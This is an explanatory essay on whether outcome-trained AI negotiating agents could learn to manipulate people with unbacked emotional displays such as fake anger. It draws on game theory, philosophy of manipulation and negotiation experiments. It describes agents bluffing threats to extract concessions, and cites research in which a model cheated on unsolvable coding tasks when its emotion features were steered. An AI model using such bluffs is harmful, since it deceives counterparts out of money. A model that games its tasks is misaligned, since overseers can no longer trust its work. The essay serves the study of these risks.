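# Could AI agents trained for results learn to manipulate people with emotional displays?

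## What an emotional display is, and what it means to optimise an agent

An emotional display is any use of words, voice or facial expression that shows an emotion, whether or not anybody feels it. Examples include a shop assistant's smile and a buyer's exasperated sigh at a price. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, can write to a customer as if it were angry, hurt, warm or afraid. A company that uses agents to sell or negotiate has a reason to tune them for results, such as a better price, more sales or more minutes of use. This tuning might teach an agent to show emotions because doing so influences people, whether or not the display accurately indicates what the agent will do next.

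### The laptop

Suppose a buyer's AI agent haggles by chat with a human seller over a laptop listed at $500. The seller would accept as little as $400 and the buyer would pay up to $480, but neither knows the other's limit. Any price between those limits leaves both better off than no sale, so they are bargaining over how to split the $80 difference. At $410, for example, the buyer gains $70 and the seller gains $10.

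Suppose the seller has come down to $460. The agent replies that it is fed up, that the price is an insult and that it is about to buy elsewhere. The seller gets scared and drops to $420. The angry message saves the buyer $40 at the seller's expense, and the seller cannot check whether the agent would really have left.

### Feeling, display and action

What someone feels, what they show and what they are about to do can differ, though everyday speech treats them as one thing. Biologists noticed this in animals some time ago. Ethologists of the 1950s and 1960s treated animal displays as automatic responses to a trigger. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* recounts how their successors came to see displays as flexible signals that serve the signaller's interests. They argued that no animal could last long if it kept giving signals that harmed it.

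Something similar holds for human faces. *An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback* describes research in which people smelled pleasant, neutral and unpleasant odours. When they knew that someone was watching, they made easily recognisable faces. When a hidden camera filmed them alone, they made fewer. Yet their ratings of the strong odours were similar either way. The audience changed the display and left the reported feeling roughly where it was. (This doesn't make faces meaningless. It does mean that a face depends on who is looking.)

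An observer has only the display to go on, a point that *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* makes central to its definition of a facial expression. People therefore draw inferences from the display. *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* reports that people in bargaining use an opponent's happy or angry expression to infer what the opponent is thinking, and adjust their concessions and tactics to match. A false display is worth producing because people make these inferences.

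Language models add a complication, since nobody knows whether they feel anything. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, identifies patterns of activity inside its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion concepts. The researchers strengthened or weakened some of these patterns while the model worked on programming tasks that it could not honestly complete. Weakening "calm" made the model cheat more, with outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" raised cheating just as much, but in some cases the model showed no emotion in its written reasoning, which stayed composed and methodical.

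Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions" and says that they don't show whether the model experiences anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes even the word "functional", arguing that the patterns change the model's output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in living things.

The dispute matters less to the laptop seller than whether the agent will walk away. An emotional display is a **backed display** if it predicts the action it implies, and an **unbacked display** if it doesn't. For example, if a seller refuses the agent's last demand, and the agent leaves in 60 of 100 such cases after showing anger but in only 10 of 100 after staying calm, its anger is backed. If it leaves in 10 of 100 either way, its anger is unbacked, and a seller who knew this would ignore it.

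Backing is therefore a matter of degree. It is a property of the agent's *policy*, the learned or fixed rule by which it chooses what to say or do in each situation, so one transcript isn't enough to establish it. Backing also doesn't depend on feeling. A program's angry messages are backed if it follows the fixed rule "write an angry message, then leave if refused". A man who always gives in makes unbacked displays even when he is truly furious.

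### How an agent works, and how developers optimise it

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text, most of it by human writers, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well. Anthropic argues that this requires some grasp of how emotions work, because an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. Later training teaches the model to play a character, usually a helpful assistant. A model can therefore write convincing anger before anyone has trained it to negotiate.

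The model becomes an agent when a developer lets its output trigger actions. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a buyer agent for a market much like the laptop example, with a list price, a private budget and a private cost. At each turn the agent produces reasoning that the seller never sees, a message to the seller, and a formal move such as an offer, an acceptance or an exit. Any emotional display to the seller appears in the message, and the action it implies appears in the formal move, so a researcher with enough logs can count how often the display predicts the move.

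The agent's operator usually steers it with a *system prompt*, instructions that come before the conversation and that the counterpart (the party on the other side) normally doesn't see. A system prompt can prescribe a tactic ("act hurt if they refuse") or give only a goal ("get the lowest price you can"), in which case the model chooses the tactic.

To optimise an agent is to change its policy so that some measured result improves. Developers can do this in several ways.

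**Reinforcement learning** changes the weights. The agent works through many practice negotiations, a program scores each one, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. When the score depends only on the result, such as the price, and not on how the agent reached it, it is an *outcome reward*. Liu and colleagues' reward for a completed deal is close to a pure case:

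R = (B − P) / |B − C|

Here B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the final price. For the laptop, B is $480 and C is $400. A deal at $480 earns 0, the same as no deal, while one at $440 earns 0.5 and one at $400 earns the maximum of 1. An offer above the budget, or a reply in the wrong format, ends the negotiation with a score of −1. The training program can calculate the score because it has both limits, though the agent is given only its own. The formula contains no term for tone or honesty. An angry sentence can raise the score only by lowering P, and if it contains a threat, the score doesn't depend on whether the agent would have carried it out.

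Liu and colleagues' seller was also a language model, which they prevented from selling below cost. The same approach works for training sellers. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller agent that learned from economic results while dealing with several simulated buyers at once.

**Fine-tuning on successful transcripts** also changes the weights, by imitation. The developer collects many conversations, keeps those that ended in a sale or a good price, and trains the model to write more like them. The model copies whatever the successful conversations have in common, including habits that had nothing to do with the success.

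In **search over prompts**, a developer or another program tries many versions of an agent's instructions and keeps those with the best results, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The search can also cover emotions directly. *EvoEmo* (2025) looks for emotional policies for negotiating agents by combining reinforcement learning with an evolutionary algorithm, which varies a set of candidates and builds new ones from the best. Its tests used language models on both sides of the negotiation.

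**A/B testing** requires no machine learning. A company randomly assigns customers to version A or version B of its agent and keeps the version that sells more. The agent therefore interacts with real people, which it seldom does in published research on the other methods.

These methods differ in how easily an outsider could spot an emotional tactic. If the prompt tells the agent to act hurt, an auditor can read that instruction. After reinforcement learning, the same tactic may exist only as a tendency in billions of weights, and an auditor would have to find it in the agent's behaviour. A/B testing can also hide the tactic, since the company may know that version B sells more without asking why.

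### Manipulation and its neighbours

Unbacked anger that costs a seller $40 looks like manipulation, but the word needs some care. The definitions used here come from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind. They start from influence in general and separate coercion, which works through incentives that a person cannot resist, from persuasion, which a person could at least in theory resist. Persuasion then divides into rational persuasion and manipulation. The laptop supplies an instance of each:

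| Form of influence | How it works | What the buyer's agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives relevant facts, sound reasons or trustworthy evidence | Link to a real listing of the same model at $430 |
| Manipulation | Exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision | Keep bringing up the seller's unrelated money worries until the seller is too anxious to think |
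| Deception, a special case of manipulation | Instils a false belief | Threaten to leave when it would in fact stay and pay more |
| Coercion | Removes any real choice | Threaten the seller with violence |

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) restates this scheme for Google DeepMind's own tests, but says that manipulation *deliberately* circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The 2024 definition of a manipulative output depends only on what the output is likely to do. This makes it easier to apply to an agent that picked up a tactic during training, where perhaps no one chose the tactic and it is unclear what "deliberately" would mean.

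Both papers separate *process harm* from *outcome harm*. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's ability to decide for themselves, and Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm is whatever bad result follows, and it may not follow at all. If the seller shrugs off the fake threat and holds out for $460, there is process harm and no loss of money. Honest persuasion can also end badly, as when a seller accepts a fair argument for $430 the day before a more generous buyer turns up. In haggling, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so a lower price can't be the mark of manipulation by itself. (European Union law, by contrast, ties its ban on manipulative AI to significant harm.)

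An emotional appeal is not manipulative in itself. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) argues that emotions, like beliefs, have standards. An emotion should rest on true beliefs and draw attention to what is relevant. Fear of an approaching tornado meets both standards, but Othello's jealousy fails because Iago has led him to believe something false about Desdemona. On this view, manipulating someone's emotions means trying to move them away from these standards, so an appeal that leads a person to a fitting emotion is not manipulative.

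*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites graphic warnings about smoking and appeals to the Golden Rule, which work on people's feelings but are not obviously manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues also accept that relevant emotional information belongs in good deliberation. Akbulut and colleagues' definition of appeals to fear covers dangers that the speaker exaggerates or invents, so it excludes accurate warnings. Likewise, if the agent buying the laptop truthfully writes that it is losing patience and will buy elsewhere unless the price reaches $430, the seller has learned something useful.

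El-Sayed and colleagues maintain that AI systems have no emotions, so they see a risk of deception whenever a system seeks rapport by appearing to have an inner life. If they are right, an agent that displays anger and will in fact leave still misleads the seller into believing that somebody is angry. The seller's other belief, that the agent will leave, is true and is the one that bears on the price.

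A backed display can still be manipulative. Noggle imagines Hansel and Gretel, who take turns choosing the restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. She already knows what he wants, so the sulk need not give her any false belief, and he may well be miserable company all evening, as his sulking led her to expect. He is still manipulating her, because he is trying to make her give his preference more weight than she should. An agent that dwells on how heartbroken the buyer's daughter will be without the laptop could be doing the same thing, even if every word is true.

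Philosophers have no agreed definition that sorts all such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the main attempts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence, since the victim usually notices them. The trickery view has trouble with nagging, which need not fool anyone. Backed anger applies pressure but tricks nobody, so it could be manipulation on the pressure view but not on the trickery view. Lists of tactics have a similar problem. El-Sayed and colleagues include anchoring, where a first number pulls later ones towards it, among their mechanisms of persuasion, and an ordinary opening offer of $350 for the laptop would be an example. They concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice.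 The test of backing leaves some of these disputes open, but researchers can measure backing.

### Three questions in one

Whether agents trained for results could learn to manipulate people with emotional displays involves three separate questions, each needing its own kind of evidence.

To use emotional displays strategically, an agent has to show anger when it helps achieve the agent's goal and drop it when it doesn't. This is harder than writing an angry message on request.

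An agent may be able to produce emotional displays but never come to use them, for instance because a low opening offer earns more than a show of anger. Whether training selects for these displays depends on the reward, the counterpart in training and the other tactics available.

Experiments between two models can't show whether emotional displays would influence people in ways that harm them. A simulated seller that gives in to anger shows how one model responds to another's text, but a human seller might be more frightened, or might laugh and close the chat. Counting tactics in real conversations isn't enough either. Akbulut and colleagues, who studied models talking with people, distinguish *propensity*, how often a model uses manipulative cues such as guilt or false urgency, from *efficacy*, how much people's beliefs or actions change afterwards. In their experiments, propensity did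 not consistently predict efficacy.

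## Emotion as a credible commitment

The laptop seller dropped the price because an angry buyer seemed likely to leave. Economists have a theory of why that inference can be reasonable and why people get angry at all. It holds that anger and guilt commit people to threats and promises they would otherwise have good reason to abandon, and that faces and voices show others this commitment.

### Tying one's own hands

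This idea builds on *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the person who makes it, and a promise is hard to believe if that person would gain by breaking it. Schelling saw that people can make such threats and promises believable by giving up some of their own freedom. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) gives the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his own army. Because the enemy knows that the general can't retreat, it may retreat instead. The general has made a *credible commitment*, a threat or promise that others have reason to believe he will carry out even when doing so would harm him.

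Promises need the same help. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that she will go to the police. She swears that she won't, but once she is free nothing holds her to it. His suggestion, as Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* recounts, was that she confess to some terrible crime of her own, so that each could inform on the other. (Most victims have nothing bad enough to confess.)

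*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and Van Veelen, 2021) works through the logic using the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split €4, in whole euros, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money will take €1 over nothing, so a proposer who thinks ahead offers €1 at most. But suppose the responder would rather get nothing than accept less than €2, and the proposer knows it. The proposer's best offer is now €2. Refusing €1 would cost the responder €1, but because the proposer expects that refusal, the responder gets an extra €1 without having to refuse anything.

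In 1987 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described emotions as guarantors of threats and promises. Robert Frank, another economist, developed the idea in a paper of the same year and in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988). According to Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, the book's main claim is that anger makes people punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by it, and guilt stops them from cheating when they would benefit. In one of Frank's examples, two friends open a restaurant. One cooks and the other keeps the books, and each could easily rob the other. They can go into business if both would feel too guilty to steal and both know this.

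A feeling can work as a commitment only if the other person knows about it. Frank (1987) uses the example of blushing in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as a blusher can be a great advantage where people need to trust each other.

This only works if blushing is hard to fake. Once an honest face attracts trust, dishonest people gain by copying it. If copying is easy, they all do it, and everyone else learns to ignore the face because it no longer predicts honesty. Frank answers, in Collins's summary, that people use emotions as signals because they are hard to fake. Collins isn't fully convinced. Many psychopaths seem perfectly trustworthy, and if cheats fail mainly because word gets around, then reputation matters more than the face.

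### Cooperators, defectors and the price of a closer look

Frank's 1987 model pairs people up for a joint venture in which each can cheat the other and nobody punishes cheats. This is a one-off *prisoner's dilemma*. Each partner earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither cheats than if both do. People are either cooperators, who never cheat, or defectors, who always do. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021) explains that people in the model carry outward signs of their type, such as posture, breathing or facial expression, and that cooperators have to give up some of their earnings to recognise one another.

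In a simple example of how cooperators and defectors balance, two cooperators paired together earn 4 each, and two defectors earn 2 each. When a defector cheats a cooperator, the defector earns 6 and the cooperator earns 0. A cooperator can give up 1 to examine possible partners closely enough to be sure of choosing another cooperator.

A careful cooperator therefore earns 4 − 1 = 3. A careless one accepts any partner. If *h* is the share of cooperators in the population, the careless cooperator earns 4 with probability *h* and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4*h*. The two earn the same when 4*h* = 3, which means *h* is 75%.

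When cooperators make up less than 75% of the population, they do better by checking whom they deal with. They find each other and earn 3, defectors are left with one another and earn 2, and the cooperators' share grows. Above 75%, cooperators do better by not checking. Defectors then meet them at random and earn 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*), which is always 2 more than the cooperators' 4*h*, and the defectors' share grows. The population settles at 75% cooperators, with just enough of them checking to keep the defectors' average at 3.

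Some defectors always survive in this model, because cooperators stop checking for them when they are rare. If checking costs *c*, cooperators make up 1 − *c*/4 of the population, which is 90% when *c* is 0.4 and 50% when *c* is 2. Above 2, cooperators who check earn less than defectors earn from each other, and cooperation dies out. Frank also concludes in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short summary for students, that the proportion of defectors rises with the cost of detecting character.

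*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* takes up Frank's argument that scrutiny will grow with the damage that cheats do, and adds that cheats may get better at deceiving the more they gain from it. This arms race between cheats and the people trying to detect them could end in a stand-off, or one side could pull ahead.

### How much anger a seller should believe

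The same kind of arithmetic applies to threats. In the laptop example, suppose the buyer would now pay up to the full list price of $500, and so would lose something by walking away from a lower price. The seller, who would still accept $400, is asking $480. The buyer gets angry and demands $20 off.

If the seller concedes, the laptop goes for $460, a gain of $60 over the seller's limit. If the seller refuses, there is some chance *q* that the anger is backed and the buyer leaves, in which case the seller gains nothing (assuming no other buyer is in sight). Otherwise the buyer grumbles and pays $480, and the seller gains $80. Refusing is therefore worth 80(1 − *q*) on average, and conceding is better when

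60 > 80(1 − *q*), or *q* > 0.25.

The threshold is the size of the demand divided by what the seller stands to lose, here 20/80. A demand for $40 off would need a *q* above 0.5, while a demand for $5 off would need only a little over 0.06, so anger can win small concessions even when the seller rather doubts it.

The seller's estimate of *q* should depend on how many buyers bluff. Suppose that 10 buyers in every 100 really would walk out, and that all of them get angry. Of the other 90, a share *f* put on the same anger, and the seller can't tell the difference. Then

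*q* = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*f*).

| Share of unbacked buyers who fake anger (*f*) | Angry buyers per 100 | Chance that the anger is backed (*q*) | Seller's better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.00 | Concede |
| One in ten | 19 | 0.53 | Concede |
| One in three | 40 | 0.25 | Either |
| One in two | 55 | 0.18 | Refuse |
| All | 100 | 0.10 | Refuse |

Anger keeps working until a third of the unbacked buyers are faking it. By then, bluffers outnumber backed buyers three to one, so it can make sense to give in to a display even when most displays are fake.

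Past that point, the bluffers also harm others. If everyone acts angry, the seller does best to refuse them all, which brings in $72 on average, compared with $60 for conceding. But ten in every hundred buyers then leave, and both they and the seller lose a sale that would have benefited them.

### When anger costs nothing to write

In Frank's theory, the difficulty of faking emotion keeps *f* below a third. Suppose that faking a convincing rage takes an unbacked buyer effort and embarrassment worth *k* dollars. If sellers concede with probability *p*, a bluff earns 20*p* − *k* on average. While that is positive, more buyers bluff and *q* falls, until sellers start to refuse. In equilibrium, a bluff just breaks even, at *p* = *k*/20, and a third of the unbacked buyers bluff.

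Well-informed sellers give in to rage only because it costs something to fake. When faking it costs $10, they give in half the time. When it costs $1, they give in 5% of the time, and when it costs nothing, they never do.

A language model can write a furious sentence as easily as a polite one. Koliofotis lists three things that can keep signals honest when the two sides have conflicting interests, and generated text does badly on all three. The first is a physical or psychological constraint that makes a false signal impossible to produce. No such constraint stops a model from writing "I'm about to buy elsewhere". The second is that the signal takes a lot of effort or resources to produce, which text does not. The third is punishment for lying, which could apply to an agent if it kept the same identity from sale to sale and sellers could share information about it.

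Even then, punishment requires someone to notice the lie, and an empty threat that works leaves no evidence behind. A seller who concedes never finds out whether the buyer would have left. (A broken promise is different, since its victim usually knows about it.)

Angry text from machines can still do harm. The calculation applies to sellers who know how often anger is real, but a person selling a laptop learned that from dealing with people, for whom rage has consequences. The seller may not even know that the buyer is a program. Until such sellers adjust, programs can bluff without consequence and make money at their expense. Sellers may adjust slowly, because those who fall for a bluff don't find out that it was one.

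### Objections to the theory

Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, think that Frank noticed something real but explained it with bad game theory. In their reading, he relies on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea of "constrained maximisation", which is roughly that it is rational to become the kind of person who cooperates with others of the same kind, even in a prisoner's dilemma. They agree with the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had argued that the idea makes no consistent mathematical sense. A game's payoffs are supposed to include everything the players care about, so if guilt makes cheating unattractive, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. If guilt doesn't change the payoffs, a rational player still cheats. Binmore (2006), in *Why cooperate*, says he feels a weary déjà vu whenever such arguments are revived, including the claim that people reliably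 signal their dispositions through involuntary expressions.

Ross and Dumouchel also link emotions to commitment, but they treat emotions as social signals rather than inner states. These signals get their meaning from cultural convention, and people use them to settle which game they are playing. In their view, the signals can support commitment in an *assurance game*, where each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does, but not in a true prisoner's dilemma.

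This objection weakens Frank's account of honesty more than his account of anger. Haggling over a laptop is closer to the ultimatum game, where one side makes a demand and the other responds, than to a prisoner's dilemma. Akdeniz and Van Veelen argue that theorists should have been studying games of this kind all along. It is mathematically consistent for a responder to truly prefer nothing to an insulting offer. They admit that a mutant that only *seems* committed would have an advantage whenever the signals are noisy, but they set this problem aside and point to behaviour: people do reject unfair offers, and chimpanzees in a similar experiment behaved differently. They suggest that the better question is therefore how humans became able to commit.

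Biologists' main objection to Frank's model is that a mutant could look honest without being honest. They compare the model to the "green beard", a thought experiment that William Hamilton devised and Richard Dawkins named, in which one gene gives its bearers both a green beard and a habit of being kind to anyone else who has one. The arrangement collapses when a mutation produces the beard without the kindness. Koliofotis concedes that Frank's formal model has this flaw. It includes honest-looking cooperators and dishonest-looking defectors but leaves out honest-looking defectors, who would drive the cooperators to extinction if they were added.

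His defence, the "red beard", draws instead on Frank's book, where one emotion causes both the behaviour and the outward sign. Sympathy makes a person help and also softens the face. If a mutation stops the helping by removing the sympathy, it also removes the soft face, so it doesn't produce a defector who looks sympathetic. The signs can be imperfect, as long as cooperators and defectors look different on average.

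The defence works only if people can't control their facial expressions independently of what they feel, and professional actors are some evidence that they can. Fessler and Quintelier's *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos* makes a similar point about spies, who keep up a pretence for years when enough is at stake. On their view, emotional signals are least reliable when the stakes are high, which is when people most need to rely on them.

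The red-beard defence is even weaker for an AI agent. Nothing in Liu and colleagues' price-based reward links an angry message to leaving. Anger and leaving might still go together, because the same weights produce both and human text often pairs them. But that link would come from the training data, and further training could break it.

Another school doubts that displays were ever mainly about honesty. In the late 1970s Dawkins and John Krebs argued that animals signal in order to manipulate others, and that receivers evolve to see through the manipulation. The psychologist Alan Fridlund, later with Carlos Crivelli, applied similar thinking to human faces. They treat a scowl as a tool for influencing whoever sees it, which need not express any inner anger. A scowl keeps working only as long as people benefit, on average, from responding to it. This account applies easily to machines because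 it doesn't require a feeling. It also makes the bluffing buyer an ordinary case, whereas under Frank's theory the bluffer has to be seen as a parasite on honest anger.

### What people can read in a face

Frank's theory makes two testable predictions. People should take a doubtful threat more seriously when it comes with anger, and they should be able to tell, at least roughly, who means it.

Lawrence Reed, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker tested the first in a 2014 experiment, which Reed and DeScioli describe in a later review. People played the ultimatum game online for one dollar. Before making an offer, each proposer saw a written demand from the responder and a short video of the responder's face. In fact, the researchers had written the demand, which was for either 50% or 70% of the money, and the video showed an actress with either an angry or a neutral expression.

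Proposers offered more to the angry face than to the neutral one when she demanded 70%, but her expression made no difference to the average offer when she demanded 50%. Responders often refuse offers below half anyway, so proposers could believe the smaller demand whatever her expression. Anger raised offers only when proposers had reason to doubt the demand, which suggests that it made the threat more credible and didn't simply frighten people into generosity.

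Reed and DeScioli found the same pattern with sadness. A player who claimed to have lost a catch of fish in a storm received about 17 fish if their face was sad and about 11 if it was neutral, with each fish worth a cent. In a second version, the experimenters confirmed that the loss was real, and players with a sad face no longer received more.

The stakes were tiny, and the faces belonged to a human on video, so the results may not carry over to angry text from a program. The finding is also awkward for the theory, because the actress's anger worked even though it was unbacked. The researchers chose her expression, so it was no evidence of whether she would refuse a low offer.

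The evidence on the second prediction is mixed. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) pooled six studies in which students talked face to face for 10 to 30 minutes, knowing they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. The students also tried to predict each other's choices, and the odds that they predicted cooperation were about 2.2 times as high for partners who cooperated as for those who didn't. For example, if students expected cooperation from 60% of the defectors, they would expect it from about 77% of the cooperators. That is better than chance, but a practised liar could still fool many people, and one of the six studies found no ability to predict cooperation.

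Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in threes for ten minutes without knowing that a game would follow. Afterwards, the students guessed one another's choices in the game no better than chance. Four gestures that earlier work by David DeSteno and colleagues had linked to selfish play (crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face) did not predict the students' choices either.

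The earlier work by DeSteno's team, which Manson and colleagues recount, matters more for machines. The team found that strangers predicted each other's play better after talking face to face than after a web chat, so text seems to remove some of the clues. People also read intentions into a humanoid robot whose movements the experimenters controlled. When it made the four gestures, they expected it to share less money with them than when it made other movements.

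### A rule in place of a face

Fessler and Quintelier separate *subjective commitment*, which comes from a person's emotions and values, from *objective commitment*, which comes from negative consequences in the outside world. Emotions can fade, and they are easy to lie about because other people can't inspect them as they can outside consequences. Their example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window makes a far more credible threat than one who only looks insane. But this can also be a trick, since the wheel may come from another car, or there may be a second one under the dashboard.

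An AI agent could bind itself to a threat more thoroughly than any person. Its developer could let the language model write the messages but have a few lines of ordinary code end the chat if the seller refuses $460. An online marketplace could hold that code, run it and show it to the seller, who would then not need to judge the agent's sincerity.

Without the marketplace, the buyer could escape its commitment by publishing one rule and running another, changing the rule after a refusal, or coming back five minutes later from a new account and paying $480. Publishing the language model's weights would be a poor substitute, because the seller would still have to test how the agent behaves.

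Better commitment can hurt the other side. A seller who can verify the rule has good reason to give up the $20, so the buyer gets the discount without deceiving anyone. Akdeniz and Van Veelen point out that in games like this one, commitment only wins a larger share of a fixed amount, and that in other settings it can leave everyone worse off. If the buyer's agent must reject any price above $430 and the seller's agent must reject any price below $450, they will never trade, even though any price between $400 and $500 would have been acceptable to both owners.

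Such a rule would, however, make the anger unnecessary. Once the seller can see that the agent will leave at $461, an angry message adds no information about what happens next, and a polite one would get the same price.

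## How people respond to emotional displays in negotiation, from humans and from machines

When an AI buyer threatens a laptop seller, the seller usually has only the message to judge the threat by. Psychologists have spent more than twenty years studying how people respond to emotional displays in negotiation, mostly by having an actor or a computer script play the emotional side. We therefore learn more from their experiments about people who receive these displays than about people who send them.

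### Two routes from a display to a concession

The main theory is "emotions as social information" (EASI), which the Amsterdam psychologist Gerben van Kleef put forward in 2009. *The Social Effects of Emotions*, a review of the field by van Kleef and Côté (2022), describes two ways a display can change another person's behaviour.

One way people respond to an emotional display is by drawing an inference from it. For example, a seller sees that a buyer is angry about a price of $460. People tend to get angry when someone blocks what they want, so the seller concludes that $460 is near or above the buyer's limit and drops the price to save the sale.

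The other is an affective reaction, in which the seller feels an emotion in response. It may be the same emotion, as when anger provokes anger, or a complementary one, such as fear in response to anger. The seller may also come to dislike the buyer. A frightened seller may give in, but an angry one may refuse to concede, so the same message can push the price either way.

According to the theory, inference matters more when people are willing and able to think a display through and find it appropriate. Feelings matter more when people are rushed, uninterested or offended. In experiments that van Kleef and Côté describe, negotiators with plenty of time took written anger as a sign that the other side was ambitious and unlikely to give in. They conceded more to angry counterparts than to happy ones. Negotiators under heavy time pressure drew no such conclusion and treated the two alike. (This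 supports only half of the theory. The hurried negotiators stopped making inferences, but their feelings did not visibly take over.)

In several studies, the other side's anger had more effect on negotiators with little power than on those with a lot. For example, a seller with three other buyers waiting has less reason to care that the current buyer is angry.

Whether an emotional display seems appropriate depends partly on its target. People infer more from anger about an offer than from anger at the person who made it. Prejudice also affects what seems appropriate. In one experiment that van Kleef and Côté cite, people offered a man a higher salary if he showed anger than if he showed sadness, while the trend for women was the reverse. Observers attributed the man's emotion to his situation and the woman's to her character. A company can invite either reaction through the name and photograph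 it gives its agent.

EASI also predicts that emotional displays work in much the same way whether expressed by a face, a voice, a sentence or an emoji. If so, a program that can only write is not at a great disadvantage.

### Angry buyers who were really a script

The best-known experiments are in *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2004). Van Kleef gives the full designs in his doctoral thesis, *Emotion in social conflict* (2004).

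In the first experiment, 128 students negotiated the sale of a consignment of mobile phones by computer. They bargained over the price, the warranty and the service contract, and could earn up to 760 points. Only sellers who reached a deal could exchange their points for tickets in a cash lottery. The students believed that the buyer was another student, but it was a program that made the same series of offers to everyone.

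After the first, third and fifth rounds, each seller saw a note in which the buyer announced its next offer. Some notes included an angry remark ("this offer makes me really angry"), others included a happy one, and the rest expressed no emotion. The experimenters told the sellers that the buyer didn't know anyone was reading the notes, so that the emotions would seem genuine.

Over six rounds, sellers lowered their demands by an average of 210 points for the angry buyer, 173 for the neutral one and 122 for the happy one. The angry buyer also made sellers angrier and left a worse impression, but they still conceded more. The program made the same offers whatever emotion it displayed, so its anger did not predict what it would do.

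A second experiment, with 103 students, was designed to explain this effect. This time the program playing the buyer conceded in small, moderate or large steps, and the sellers estimated its limits on a 15-point scale, where a higher number meant a tougher buyer. When the steps were small, sellers put the limit at 9.0 for an angry buyer and 7.2 for a happy one, and they conceded 240 points to the angry buyer and 73 to the happy one. When the steps were large, they conceded 208 and 166 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Sellers seem to have used the buyer's mood as a clue mainly when its concessions were small. Their estimates of the buyer's limits explained only part of the effect of anger.

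The third experiment is the closest to an AI agent that writes directly to a seller. Its 77 participants saw the private notes and also received messages that the buyer knowingly sent them. The two could conflict. These were the sellers' average demands, in points:

| Buyer's private notes | Buyer sends happy messages | Buyer sends angry messages |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 541 | 522 |
| Angry | 465 | 532 |

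Anger in the buyer's private notes lowered sellers' demands a lot, but only if the buyer's messages were friendly. Sellers who received angry messages demanded almost as much as those whose buyer was cheerful throughout. Van Kleef suggests that the angry messages frightened sellers and distracted them from the notes, and sellers did report more fear after receiving them. Anger in the notes had more effect than anger aimed at the seller, and an agent's angry message is aimed at the seller.

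Other experiments have found that people make concessions to open anger, so this result isn't conclusive. A meta-analysis of 64 published and unpublished studies found that negotiators who show negative emotions generally win larger concessions, and that their counterparts trust them less.

### When the other side can leave

Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) point out that the well-known studies of anger did not allow negotiations to end in an impasse. In the Amsterdam experiments, the computer stopped the talks after the sixth round, and the researchers left out the few sellers who had already agreed. The 210-point figure measures how far sellers moved, so it doesn't show how many sales the anger would have prevented.

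People can leave a negotiation without a deal, and in one study this happened more often when there was more frustration. Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, analysed 2,025 text conversations between people playing the buyer and seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. Overall, 19% failed to settle, with a failure rate of 33% in the most frustrated quarter of conversations and 6% in the least frustrated quarter. Participants rated the frustration themselves, and failing to settle may have affected their ratings. Disputes also stir up stronger feelings than ordinary sales do. In a similar collection of negotiations without a grievance, only 3% ended without a deal.

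Van Kleef and Côté describe ways that showing anger can hurt a negotiator. When several negotiators were forming a coalition, angry ones got a larger share if they were included, but the others disliked them and included them less often. In another experiment, people were more likely to deceive an angry counterpart. In a third, negotiators who had given in to anger secretly took revenge by assigning the angry person unpleasant tasks.

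Only some of these drawbacks would affect an agent's reward in training. Liu and colleagues' price-based reward gives a lost sale a score of zero, so an agent that drives sellers away would score badly. But if a seller agrees to $420 and then packs the laptop carelessly, the agent's score doesn't change.

### Disappointment, sadness and guilt

According to van Kleef and Côté, disappointment and worry can win concessions, as anger can, but they do it by working as a call for help. Disappointment makes the other side feel guilty, especially if both belong to the same group. Sadness is less dependable, because it produces sympathy only when the other person has some reason to care, such as a cooperative relationship or the prospect of meeting again.

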